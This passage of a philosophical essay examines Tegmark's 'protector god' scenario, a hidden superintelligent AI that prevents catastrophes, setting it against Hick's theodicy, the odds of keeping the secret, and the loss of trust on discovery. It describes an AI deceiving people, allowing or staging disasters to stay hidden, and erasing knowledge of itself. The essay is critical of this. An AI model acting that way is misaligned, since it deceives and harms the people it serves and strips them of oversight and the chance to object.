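A hidden protector also denies people the comfort of knowing they are safe. If Scheffler is right that people's projects depend on humanity having a future, the protector would secure that future but leave people as unsure of it as before. People would also miss out on much of the AI's knowledge. Tegmark points out that a protector god can share only technology that people are able to reinvent and understand, and that it may hold back progress to avoid detection. About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. An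 AI that withheld those cures to preserve people's sense of purpose would do terrible harm to the sick.

How much the deception itself matters depends on whether people want to make a difference or only to feel that they do. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give anyone the experience of writing a great novel. He thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in it, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hidden protection is a milder deception, since the townspeople really do fill sandbags and make friends, and are wrong only in believing that the sandbags protect the town. But someone who would refuse the machine has a reason to want to know about the dam.

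If the protector only prevents catastrophes, it seems better on balance for people to know about it. The case for secrecy is stronger if an AI would otherwise take over every task, but keeping the secret would then mean deceiving people about far more.

### Hick on courage and a hidden God

Tegmark compares his scenario to the old religious problem of why a good God would allow suffering. One well-known answer, which the British philosopher John Hick set out in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), closely resembles the case for a hidden protector.

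Hick thought that God wants people to become good through their own choices, because goodness they have struggled for is worth more than goodness they were born with. This requires a world in which things can go wrong. Hick imagines a world in which nobody can come to harm, where a climber who slips floats gently to the ground and a murderer's bullet melts into the air. Nobody there could be brave, because nothing is dangerous, and nobody could show much compassion, because nobody needs help. He also thought that God must not be too evident, because people who could plainly see an all-powerful being watching them would hardly be free to choose whether to trust and obey it. In his view, God therefore keeps an "epistemic distance", and the world looks as though there might be no God.

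Hick believed that the danger and suffering in the world are real. But if courage depends on what people believe, it may not require real danger. A woman who runs into a burning house to save a child is brave even if, unknown to her, the fire could not have hurt either of them. A protector who secretly made every fire harmless would preserve her courage and save the people who now die in fires. The protector would also deceive her more deeply than Hick's God, who hides only himself, because she would have a false belief about the fire.

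G. Stanley Kane objected to Hick's argument in 1975, saying that people can develop patience and strength of character without great evils. He thought they could learn as much from helping a spouse finish a doctoral dissertation as from nursing a child through a long illness. Research on growth after trauma gives Kane some support, because people's relationships and sense of mastery improved after good events as well as bad ones. If he is right, people don't need real or imaginary catastrophes to develop these qualities.

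William Rowe argued that there is far more suffering than anyone could need. His best-known example is a fawn that burns in a forest fire and dies slowly with nobody there to learn from it. Hick's answer to such cases is that if all suffering obviously served some good purpose, people would have no reason to relieve it, so some of it has to look pointless. That may explain why there is some pointless suffering, but it does little to explain the amount.

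Hick also accepted that suffering breaks many people instead of improving them. He relied on a life after death in which they could continue to develop. Tegmark's protector god has nothing like that to offer a child who dies in a disaster it could have prevented.

The argument for hiddenness also has problems. A girl who knows her father is watching can still learn to be kind, and many people who were certain of God's existence have risked their lives for others. The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg argues that a loving God would not let people who are willing to believe remain in doubt. Similarly, frightened people who would be glad to know they are safe can reasonably ask why their protector doesn't tell them.

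### How long the secret could last

Tegmark accepts that his protector god would have to let some preventable suffering happen, because otherwise its existence would become too obvious. He compares it to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know about German submarine attacks in advance but prevent only some of them. The real codebreakers' colleagues also used cover stories, which can make it unnecessary to let people die to keep a secret if they are good enough. Before attacking an enemy convoy they had found through decoded messages, they often sent a plane for its crew to see, so that the enemy would blame the plane.

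A protector who wanted to stay hidden might have to allow some harm, depending on how often people expect the disaster. Suppose a river has a 5 percent chance of flooding each year. The chance of a century without a flood is less than 1 percent, so people would start to wonder why the floods had stopped. The protector would have to let the river flood now and then.

Nuclear war is different because people have so little experience of it. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it would still be about 45 percent over 80 years, and would fall to 5 percent only after about 300 years. A protector who prevented only civilizational catastrophes could therefore prevent all of them for centuries and stay hidden, as long as people did not notice how it prevented them.

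But the protector would also have to keep people believing in the danger, which is harder. Suppose historians today think it equally likely that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 percent or 0.01 percent. After 300 years without a war, their successors should think the lower figure about 20 times as likely. They would conclude that the world had been fairly safe all along and stop worrying, without suspecting a protector.

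To prevent this, the AI would have to stage near misses or let smaller disasters happen. It would then be frightening people, or killing some of them, to preserve a sense of purpose in the rest. Few people seem to get much purpose from civilizational risks anyway, so keeping them afraid would achieve little.

### What discovery would do to trust

If people found out that an AI had been protecting them for fifty years, some would surely be relieved, as many people in Hawaii were. Others would be angry that it had left them in fear for so long. People in Hawaii blamed officials for an accident that took 38 minutes to correct, and people might well be less forgiving of a deliberate deception.

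The comparison with the officials in Hawaii is incomplete because they had not saved anyone, and the AI would have. Britain kept its wartime codebreaking secret until the 1970s, and when the story came out, the codebreakers became national heroes. But they had hidden their work mainly to deceive an enemy, while a hidden protector would be deceiving the people it protects.

How people would react to discovering a hidden protector would depend largely on the harm it had allowed. A father whose daughter drowned in a flood that the AI allowed so that it could stay hidden would have little reason to be grateful, even if it had prevented three nuclear wars. The more disasters a protector allows for the sake of secrecy, the more people will have a grievance if they discover it.

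Discovery would also change how people saw their own pasts. A retired diplomat who had spent thirty years on arms control might learn that her treaties had prevented nothing. Scientists could not be sure which of their ideas the AI had given them while they slept. People who had felt a sense of purpose all their lives would lose some of it in a day, and those near death would have little time to find a new one.

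People might also learn that they are protected too late to be comforted by it. The AI could announce that everyone had been safe for years and would remain so, but it would have just admitted to deceiving them. After the false missile alert in Hawaii, some people did not know whether to believe the messages that there was no missile.

In one version of Tegmark's story, the AI erases people's knowledge that it exists, and it could presumably do so again whenever someone discovered it. That would solve the problem of trust only by taking away people's chance to object. People might also mistrust a protector that announced itself from the start, but they could argue about what it should be allowed to do, and they would know which dangers they still had to deal with themselves.
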